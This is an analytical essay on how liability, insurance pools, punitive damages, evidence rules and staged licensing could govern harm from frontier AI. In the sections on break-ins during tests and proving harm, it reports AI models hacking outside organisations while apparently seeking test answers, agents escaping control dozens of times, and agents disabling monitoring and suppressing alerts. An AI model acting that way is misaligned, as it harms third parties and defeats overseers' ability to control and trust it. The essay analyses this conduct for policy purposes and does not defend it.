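There is evidence that such requirements can work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas producers in Texas, where the state made it harder for firms to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small firms' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell, with most of that production moving to larger firms with better records. But oil wells are numerous and familiar, so insurers have far more evidence for judging the risk than they would with a frontier model.

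### Sharing the cost, as nuclear operators do

Nuclear power offers a model for raising more money than one insurer or company could. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators carry $500 million of private insurance for each large nuclear site. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together the two layers come to about $16 billion. The operators' liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what further compensation to provide. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

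Five AI developers that each pledged $10 billion could cover the $50 billion disaster in the same way. Victims would be more likely to be paid, and each developer would have a reason to care about the other four's safety, but less reason to prevent a disaster of its own. A developer that caused the disaster would lose $10 billion instead of $22 billion, so the safeguards would save it at most $200 million, half of what they cost. The pool would therefore have to inspect its members or charge careless ones more.

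After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. But they also need a federal licence for every reactor, so Price-Anderson provides little evidence of how well a pool would prevent accidents without licensing. Its cap on liability also protects the industry from the cost of its worst accidents.

### When insurers reduce risk

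Insurance spreads losses but doesn't always reduce them. A company whose insurer will pay has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout examines when insurers reduce losses enough to outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but the company did not fund the study.

For insurance to make companies more careful, they must first be taking too little care for a reason that an insurer can correct. The classic reason is that a company is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay in full for the harm it caused. A company may also neglect safety research because rivals would benefit from it, or hurry because the first product to market wins most of the customers. It may expect a government bailout, or its founders may be too optimistic. Trout finds many of these problems at frontier AI developers, particularly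 with catastrophic risks.

Insurers then have to find out how careful their customers are and act on what they learn. They can inspect a company, raise its premium, make it bear part of each loss or refuse to cover it. They can also pay for research, as American car insurers did when they funded an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But insurers have also set prices too low to win customers, and have encouraged companies to treat precautions as a formality or hide information that could help claimants.

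Trout expects insurers to be most useful for large accidents that harm third parties. A customer harmed by a chatbot's bad advice can switch to another one, which gives the developer some reason to improve its product even without liability. People outside the company have no such way to press it to prevent a model from copying itself to other servers during testing and committing cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

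Frontier AI meets the first condition better than the second. The models change quickly and catastrophes are rare, so insurers have few past losses to base prices on. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It could learn from all the major developers and would not have to undercut competitors. Trout doesn't expect one to form unless the law requires this cover, and would bar developers from meeting the requirement with an insurer they own alone.

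Trout thinks this arrangement also works best if liability doesn't depend on fault, because a company then has less to gain from legal manoeuvres. This conflicts with the case for negligence. Negligence works better when developers have limited assets and no insurance, and in Shavell's model a company would not buy liability insurance under it because taking reasonable care is cheaper. Strict liability works better if insurance is compulsory and the insurer can judge the developer's precautions.

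### What insurers have done so far

Insurers have mostly been cautious because, EconoFact explains, they lack reliable data on AI losses and fear very large ones. Many policies, including cyber and general business liability insurance, already cover some harm from AI, and some insurers have responded by excluding it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Such exclusions can be hard to apply if nobody can show whether AI played a part in, say, a cyberattack.

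Other insurers see AI risk as a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover companies for losses caused by their AI tools' mistakes. Such policies deal with routine failures and are of little use after a catastrophe.

AI developers appear to have little insurance of their own. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, but another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.6% of the $50 billion disaster.

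Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe one (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list every conceivable danger in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, which has already fallen short for Anthropic by not fully covering a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The filing also disclosed that Anthropic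 has promised to cover certain customers' losses without limit, and those customers could compete with accident victims for the company's money.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Some possible harms are too large for any insurer or pool to cover. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make developers pay for such risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them. The developer would owe punitive damages based on the much worse accident that might have happened, as well as compensation for the smaller one.

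Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but no court could collect the $10 trillion. Suppose the model also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that the developer could pay for. If a court would order the developer to pay $10 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer's expected payment is $1 billion, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

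The developer must be able to afford the $10 billion, as Anthropic could. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, which few developers could pay. The smaller accident and the catastrophe must also have similar causes. A precaution that halved the chance of the smaller accident would save the developer $500 million in expected damages, even if it left the catastrophe just as likely. A precaution that worked only against the catastrophe would save the developer nothing.

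The court also has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the right punitive damages would be $100 billion. A licensing authority has to make much the same estimate, although the court would have a real accident to study.

American law is another obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly serious misconduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has also held that very large awards can violate the constitutional right to due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it rejected $2 million in punitive damages over a repainted car that had lost $4,000 in value. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and that when the compensation is substantial, the limit may be an amount equal to it.

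If punitive damages were limited to nine times the compensable harm, a court could award $10 billion only after a smaller accident that caused at least $1.1 billion of such harm. At a ratio of one to one, the accident would have to cause at least $10 billion. After an accident that caused $100 million of harm, a court could add at most $900 million, even at the higher ratio. The developer would then expect to pay $90 million for the catastrophic risk, 9% of what Weil's formula requires.

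The Court has sometimes counted harm that could have happened but did not. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of a $10 trillion catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature could instead impose a fine payable to the state, which would avoid the ratio. But the fine would have to satisfy the separate constitutional ban on excessive fines, and an official would still have to estimate the risk.

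## Would harm from AI be noticed, traced and proved in court?

Anthropic's $146.6 billion is of no use to a victim who never sues. Economists call an injurer a "disappearing defendant" if nobody brings it to court or proves its responsibility there, however much it could pay. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) separates this problem from that of judgment-proof injurers, which have too little money to pay the damages they owe. Earlier writers had treated the two as the same.

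A developer's limited assets reduce what it pays only when the damages exceed those assets. A developer with $22 billion still pays in full for a $10 million accident, so it has good reason to prevent one. The chance of escaping liability, however, reduces the expected payment for harm of any size. If victims sue and win only 44% of the time, the developer expects to pay 44 cents for each dollar of harm it does, and having more assets doesn't change that.

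A developer that can't pay for all the harm and one that might escape liability can face the same expected payment. Suppose the $50 billion disaster in the earlier example has a 2% chance of happening. The expected payment is $440 million for a developer that has $22 billion and is certain to lose in court, and also for one that has unlimited money and a 44% chance of losing. Both gain equally from making the disaster less likely, so the simplest models treat the two problems alike. The developers' incentives differ if a precaution makes the disaster smaller. Suppose a system for shutting a model down quickly costs $100 million and would limit the harm to $30 billion. The first developer would still owe more than its $22 billion, so the system would save it nothing. The second developer's expected payment would fall by $176 million, which is more than the system costs.

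| Developer | Expected payment without the system | Expected payment with it | Saving | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22bn of assets, certain to lose in court | $440m | $440m | $0 | No |
| Unlimited assets, 44% chance of losing in court | $440m | $264m | $176m | Yes |

The system prevents $400 million of expected harm, but the developer with $22 billion has no reason to buy it, because the developer would lose everything with or without it.

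The remedies differ too. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe punitive damages as the typical solution for disappearing defendants, but such damages are little help against a company that could not pay the original sum. If one victim in four sues and wins, a court can restore the incentive to take care by awarding four times the harm. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation, roughly the most the Supreme Court has said it would normally accept, could make up for a chance of losing as low as 10%, but no multiplier works if nobody ever traces the harm.

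Problems of proof also weaken the argument that negligence suits developers with limited assets. The developer with $22 billion bought the $400 million safeguards under negligence because carelessness exposed it to $440 million in expected damages. But a careless company does not have to pay for an accident that would have happened anyway. Careful developers have a 0.5% chance of disaster and careless ones 2%, so a quarter of the careless developers' disasters would have happened even with care. If courts could identify those cases, carelessness would add only $330 million to the developer's expected damages, the same as under strict liability, and it would not buy the safeguards. When Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan include this limit on liability, negligence can work better than strict liability for judgment-proof companies, equally well, or worse, depending on the kind of precaution.

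### How a harm can fail to reach a court

Some victims never learn that they were harmed. The hospital group knew that its computers had failed, but the owner of a copied database may notice nothing because the original is still in place. Prior approval does not require a complaint, but it relies on tests, so the regulator will miss any harmful behaviour that nobody tested for.

Other harms are too small for any one person to pursue. If a model's bad tax advice costs a million people $50 each, the total is $50 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $50. Class actions, which combine many people's claims in one case, can help if the losses are similar enough. Prior approval has an advantage if testing reveals the fault, because one review protects all million users. It helps less with a harm like weaker critical thinking, which several states now blame on ChatGPT, because a regulator would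 struggle to measure that in a test or decide how much of it to allow.

Delay defeats lawsuits because legal deadlines pass, companies close, and other possible causes of the harm accumulate. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, expects some AI harms to develop gradually through their effects on culture, information or the environment. Prior approval would probably miss most of these as well, because a few weeks of testing cannot show the effects of ten years of use. A regulator could make continued monitoring a condition of the licence, but it would then rely on evidence from after the release.

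When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the developer can blame the user. A woman suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Prior approval could work better than liability for a model like Heron, whose dangerous ability showed up in testing, because the regulator could limit who used it. It would do little to stop a gunman from getting help through ordinary conversation, since almost any useful chatbot can provide that help.

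Harm may also involve several companies. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia whose medical chatbot, built on an American company's open model, gives patients false information. The local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the law has not settled whether the American developer shares it. In other cases, the victim may be unable to prove which company's model was used. If an intruder used one of two models and either is equally likely, the victim can show only a 50% chance against each developer, and a civil court normally requires more than that. A regulator that reviews both models before release does not have to establish later which one was used. But it would miss dangers that arise only when somebody combines the models, and it might have no power over a foreign model.

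The strongest argument for prior approval is that a developer would have to hand over evidence from its own files before release, as Larkspur would have had to do with Heron. But a developer applying for permission can still choose which tests to run and how to describe them.

### What the courts have received

The best-known American cases concern the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's owner, Character Technologies, its founders and Google for negligence, wrongful death and product liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it, and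 declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, before any court had decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

Adam Raine, aged 16, died on 11 April 2025. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him explicit instructions for suicide, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of the product. More than 15 months later, the case does not appear to have reached a verdict or a settlement.

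Many more lawsuits have followed. Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, had worked with other lawyers to bring a dozen cases against OpenAI in California before it filed four more on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A San Francisco court is handling many of them together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that Habib had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These details matter because the family has to show that Habib would have lived but for the chatbot, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide. Two other claimants survived what they describe as psychosis brought on by ChatGPT. In another case, a Florida pastor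 says ChatGPT's medical advice delayed treatment for a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

These cases show that people can connect some AI harms to a developer and find lawyers willing to sue. But in nearly all of them the injured person was the user. The family knew which product was involved, and the conversations were often still in the user's account. The Florida State University case is an exception, since the victims had no relationship with OpenAI, but police investigate a mass shooting thoroughly and can search the gunman's devices. Somebody harmed by an unknown intruder using an unknown model has none of these advantages. The chatbot suits are therefore weak evidence that developers would be held liable for the harms that most worry safety researchers.

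State governments can avoid part of the problem of proof. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of hiding serious risks from the public (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that these states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state that proves deception does not usually have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It also has lawyers on staff and can act for many people with small losses.

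### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July without yet knowing which model was behind it (Willison, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026). OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. The models seem to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face found that they had reached five customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

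That announcement led Anthropic to search the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, beginning in April, and two of the three told Anthropic they had not noticed (both figures are from ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

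Hugging Face is a technology company with the skills to detect an attack. If it had missed this one, Anthropic might not have searched its records that month, and two organisations might still not know that a model had been inside their systems. Neither could have sued without Anthropic's message. The harm in these cases was small, but nothing suggests that the two organisations would have noticed sooner if a model had quietly done more damage.

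Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack ten weeks after it happened, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST wants a court order against development practices that let AI agents harm outsiders. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, so LASST argues that responding to the incident diverted its staff and resources. Hugging Face has a much more obvious injury, but it didn't bring the suit, and it worked with OpenAI on the response. It may have judged that a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover, or preferred to stay on good terms with a large AI company.

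State officials acted sooner. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Iowa's October lawsuit includes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance (an interference with rights the whole community shares). OpenAI replies that California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

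California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI told state investigators that it lost control of agents during tests on more than 80 occasions. If a court counted each occasion as one violation, the penalties would come to about $400,000, which is trivial for a company with quarterly revenue of $10 billion. The total could be far higher if the court counted each consumer OpenAI misled as a violation.

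A licence required only for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The danger came from testing, and a law that made developers test their models before release would have required more testing. A licence covering training and testing could have set conditions for keeping models isolated, but paperwork might not have been enough to show that developers met them. Anthropic thought its models had no internet access during the tests, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, and would presumably have told a regulator the same, so an inspector would have had to check the connection.

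### Making harm easier to prove

American courts can already order a defendant to hand over documents, and state investigators can demand them before they sue, but neither power guarantees a full answer. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI met its demands with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If a state attorney general has to fight for these records, a bereaved family will probably have more trouble getting them.

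Compelled disclosure also comes too late for people who do not know they have a claim, and it cannot produce records that do not exist. Boone cites OpenAI's report in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator asking for the same records before release would have the same gap in its evidence.

A presumption of causation shifts the burden of proof. For example, if the hospital group showed that the intruder had used Heron and that Larkspur had skipped a required safeguard, the court would assume that the missing safeguard caused the harm. Larkspur would then have to prove that the break-in would have happened anyway. The European Union's revised product liability rules use presumptions in some cases. A modest improvement in victims' chances of winning can change what a developer does. The developer that could pay the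 whole $50 billion but faced a 50% chance of a successful suit did not buy the $400 million safeguards. It would buy them if that chance rose to 54%.

The hospital group would still need to discover that Heron was involved, which may be the hardest part. A presumption can also make a developer pay for harm it did not cause, if it cannot prove otherwise. Companies that delete users' conversations to protect their privacy are especially at risk. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm.

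Another fix is to make damages proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Courts normally award full damages if that probability is above 50% and nothing otherwise. When the only evidence is statistical, victims therefore win only if carelessness more than doubled the risk. For example, a developer that can pay in full and whose victims always sue might choose between the $400 million safeguards and a set that costs $100 million but cuts the chance of disaster only from 2% to 1.2%.

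| Missing safeguards would have cut the risk to | Expected harm added by carelessness | Chance that carelessness caused a given disaster | Expected damages, all or nothing | Expected damages, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $750m | 75% | $1bn | $750m |
| 1.2% | $400m | 40% | $0 | $400m |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a developer can skip the cheaper safeguards and pay no damages, even though those safeguards would prevent expected harm worth four times their cost. Proportional damages match the added harm in both cases.

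The percentages would be hard to estimate. A court would need to know how much a safeguard reduces the risk of a harm that may never have happened before, and the two sides' experts would disagree. Courts have occasionally divided responsibility by market share instead. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court did so for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, because the women could not tell which company had made it. But those manufacturers had all used the same formula, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a developer's market share is a poor guide to the chance that its model helped an intruder. Proportional damages can also weaken deterrence if victims could have proved their case in full, because the developer then pays for only part of the harm it did.

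Incident reports could help victims who would otherwise never learn of the harm, but the present rules do little for them. Under California's S.B. 53, developers report incidents to the state, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators and had made 27 of them public. A duty to tell affected organisations directly would be more useful to them than a report to the state.

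Using reports as evidence can discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic chose to search its test records and publish what it found, but a company that expected a lawsuit over each discovery might search less thoroughly. American aviation law addresses this problem by barring lawyers from using the official accident board's conclusions in a suit for damages, though they can use much of the factual evidence that investigators collect. A similar rule for AI would encourage candour, but victims would have to pay their own experts to interpret the facts.

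## How does the answer change when harm cannot be undone?

Better rules of evidence help only if a court can still provide a useful remedy once the case is proved. Some harm from a frontier model would be permanent. This could happen in three ways, each of which would make a different assumption behind liability false.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

Money cannot repair some kinds of harm, such as the death of the hospital patient, so damages don't make the victim whole. They can still deter, because a court can put a figure on a death and Larkspur will want to avoid paying it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) calls losses such as the extinction of a species incommensurable, meaning that people don't value a species in the way they value money, not that its loss is infinitely bad. Any figure a court chooses will therefore be open to dispute, and if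 it is too low, developers will take too little care. But harm of this kind doesn't make lawsuits useless. The law relies partly on liability to make drivers careful, even though people die in car crashes.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If Larkspur keeps Heron's weights on its own servers, it can respond to the attack on the hospitals by cutting off the intruder, adding safeguards or withdrawing Heron. If the weights have been published or stolen, other people hold copies that neither Larkspur nor a judge can retrieve. Liability normally relies on the first harm leading to a correction, but once others have the weights, a lawsuit can make Larkspur pay without stopping the next attack. The threat of damages can still influence Larkspur before release, provided that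 it expects to pay for the later attacks as well as the first.

Permanence alone is not a reason for caution. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible. Publishing a weak model's weights needs no special precautions, even though it is as permanent as publishing Heron's.

The worst disasters could leave nobody able to claim damages. A war or pandemic might stop the courts from working, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. The expected payment for such a disaster is zero however rich the developer is, so this problem is separate from a developer's inability to pay. Compulsory insurance doesn't solve it, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a loss that nobody will be able to claim. A developer has a financial incentive to prevent such a disaster only if it has to pay beforehand, for example through a tax on risky releases or the punitive damages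 that Weil would award after a smaller accident.

### The value of waiting for information

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. The authorities could still log a preserved forest if they later learned that the timber was worth more, but they could not restore a logged forest if they learned the opposite. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should value logging at less than its expected benefits, because it destroys the option to preserve the forest. The OECD credits their paper, and a similar one that the economist Claude Henry published the same year, with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible choice.

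Fisher later listed three conditions for this extra value: the costs or benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. A regulator that holds a model back for six months without learning anything loses six months of benefits and gains none of this value.

### Test first or release at once?

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society if it is safe, but has a 5% chance of causing a loss of $500 billion. Releasing it at once is worth, on average, 95% of $10 billion minus 5% of $500 billion, or −$15.5 billion, so it is better not to release it, which is worth zero.

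Now suppose a test costs $2 billion, including the cost of delay, and catches 80% of dangerous models without failing any safe ones. The chance of disaster falls from 5% to 1%, so the expected loss falls from $25 billion to $5 billion. Testing first is worth $9.5 billion minus $5 billion minus $2 billion, or $2.5 billion.

If the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, the loss might be only $20 billion. Releasing it immediately would then be worth $8.5 billion, compared with $7.3 billion for testing it first. The test would be just as accurate, but it would no longer prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

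| Loss if the model is dangerous | Release at once | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $8.5bn | $7.3bn | Release at once |
| $100bn | $4.5bn | $6.5bn | Test first |
| $500bn | −$15.5bn | $2.5bn | Test first |
| $1,000bn | −$40.5bn | −$2.5bn | Do not release |

A possible loss of $100 billion illustrates what Arrow and Fisher added. Testing first is worth $2 billion more than immediate release, even though immediate release passes an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Testing becomes the better choice once the possible loss exceeds $50 billion, but above $750 billion it is no longer worth its cost.

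The answer also depends on how accurate the test is. When the possible loss is $500 billion, using a test that catches fewer than 70% of dangerous models is worse than releasing no models. A test that catches 80% also loses its advantage if it wrongly fails more than about a quarter of safe models.

A developer might run the test even if the law doesn't require it. Suppose it would earn the whole $10 billion and is certain to be sued if disaster strikes. If it has more than $50 billion to lose, it will test. But if it has only $20 billion, it will count the disaster as only $20 billion of harm and release the model at once, although the release is worth −$15.5 billion to society. If the disaster would destroy the courts, even the richest developer has no financial reason to pay for the test.

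### When only use reveals the danger

The test in this example exposes nobody to the danger. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with "learning by doing", where harm becomes visible only after people start using the technology. If regulators can learn only from use, they learn nothing by delaying it.

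Suppose a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year but has an 11% chance of also doing $100 billion of damage a year. Releasing it to everybody loses $1 billion on average in the first year. But if a year of full use shows for certain whether the model is harmful, the developer can withdraw a harmful model and keep a safe one in use. The second year is then worth 89% of $10 billion on average, so the release gains $7.9 billion over the two years. If nobody can withdraw the model, the second year also loses $1 billion on average, and the release loses $2 billion in total.

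Gans finds that some early use can be worthwhile even if it is irreversible. In this example, the best plan is to release the model to about 45% of users in the first year, and to everybody in the second if no harm has appeared. This plan gains about $1 billion. But Gans assumes that damage and the chance of noticing it both rise in proportion to use. Heron doesn't fit this assumption well, because one intruder could do enormous damage however few other people had access.

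Acemoglu and Lensman concluded in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) that society should adopt a technology like generative AI gradually while learning about its risks. Gans traces his disagreement with this conclusion to their assumption that knowledge of the risks comes with time, whether or not anybody uses the technology.

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory tests to work less well when the outcome depends on how people react, as with students who stop working because AI can do their assignments. A school can often reverse that kind of harm by changing its rules. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model is good at breaking into computers, as Larkspur's testers did. The argument for learning through use is therefore weakest for a dangerous ability that a test can detect, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights.

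### Testing, approval and liability together

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) compared compulsory testing, approval and liability mathematically in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They have since changed their assumptions, which changed their recommendation.

In the 2023 version, the developer chooses how novel to make its AI model. A more novel model is more useful, but its harm is harder to predict. The developer suffers from the harm only as much as any one household does, so without regulation it builds a model that is too risky. If nobody can test the model and release is irreversible, the government can solve this problem with a legal limit on novelty.

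When testing is possible, approval alone is not enough. Suppose the regulator approves any model whose benefits exceed its harm, and the developer can choose between two designs. The cautious design would earn $10 billion and do $1 billion of harm, and the bolder one would earn $12 billion and do $11 billion of harm. Both would pass, so the developer would build the bolder one because it earns more, even though society would gain only $1 billion from it, compared with $9 billion from the cautious design. Compulsory testing alone fails too, because the developer can release the model despite a bad result.

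Unlimited liability solves the problem in this version because the developer then pays for all the harm, but the problem remains if liability is capped at the developer's revenue. Suppose a model would earn $10 billion and has a 10% chance of doing $150 billion of harm. The expected harm is $15 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion, so it releases the model untested.

Adding a compulsory test changes that decision. If the test shows that the model is harmful, the developer has nothing to gain from release, because damages would take all its revenue. If the model proves safe, the developer releases it and keeps the $10 billion. Testing and limited liability together therefore come close to the best possible result without requiring approval. They fall short only because testing delays some models that are safe enough to release at once.

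This result depends on Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption that a test on a tiny number of users reveals the harm completely. They also assume that everybody starts with the same view of the risks and that the developer always pays what it owes, up to the limit. If the test left serious doubt, a developer would again weigh its full revenue against a limited payment.

Later versions of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* drop the choice of novelty and begin with a model that already exists. In the latest, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic they are. Even unlimited liability can then fail. In the test-or-release example, suppose the developer could pay the whole $500 billion but thought the chance of disaster was 0.2% instead of 5%. By its own estimate, immediate release would be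 worth about $9 billion and testing first only $7.8 billion, so it would skip the test.

A tax on expected harm could correct this if the regulator knew what each developer believed. But a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was.

The best policy in this version has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or only a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, and limited liability doesn't matter because the policy controls release directly. Britain's financial regulator has run such trials since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have adopted the approach. Finance is an easier case than dangerous AI, though, because a bank can usually repay customers who lose money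 in a trial.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the developer's estimate were the correct one, the same policy could hold back a useful model. They also assume that a first-stage release can be reversed. If it can't, there is no second stage, and the regulator permits or forbids release depending on whether it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Larkspur could probably keep a trial of Heron reversible by giving vetted customers access on its own servers, but not by sending them the weights, because a leak could not be undone.

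The two versions support different parts of a combined policy. The 2023 version gives a reason to keep liability even if a regulator approves each model, because approval doesn't stop a developer from building the riskiest model that will pass. The 2026 version gives a reason to let the regulator make the final decision if developers are too optimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment.

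### What caution costs

Delay causes permanent losses too. Sunstein notes that all losses are irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get lost time back. Suppose a safe model would save 1,000 lives a month by helping doctors, and testing it takes three months. If the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the delay leads to 2,850 deaths on average. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models would prevent more deaths than the delay causes only if a dangerous model would kill more than about 71,000 people.

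Approving a dangerous model is still harder to correct than waiting too long. A regulator that realises it has waited too long can approve the model the next day and prevent further losses, but it may be unable to do anything about a dangerous model it has already approved, particularly if the developer has published the weights.

Regulation can also be hard to reverse. Posner has described early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as buying the option to slow global warming more cheaply later. But Sunstein reports that other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, because nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions. AI developers could not recover the cost of complying with a licensing law either, and those that had already paid might lobby to keep it as a barrier to competitors. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the law, but it would not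 make up for the loss of companies that the law had kept from starting.

An unregulated market can also become stuck with one technology. Gans cites research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and the industry then struggled to switch to other designs. AI companies could likewise commit to one technical approach before its harms become clear. Gans suggests that governments fund alternatives so that regulators have a safer option.

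Developers can release models in stages without a law requiring it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues present this release as a real example of the voluntary trials in their theory, and recall that many people found the idea implausible when they first presented it. In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) also prefers small experiments to a pause in development.

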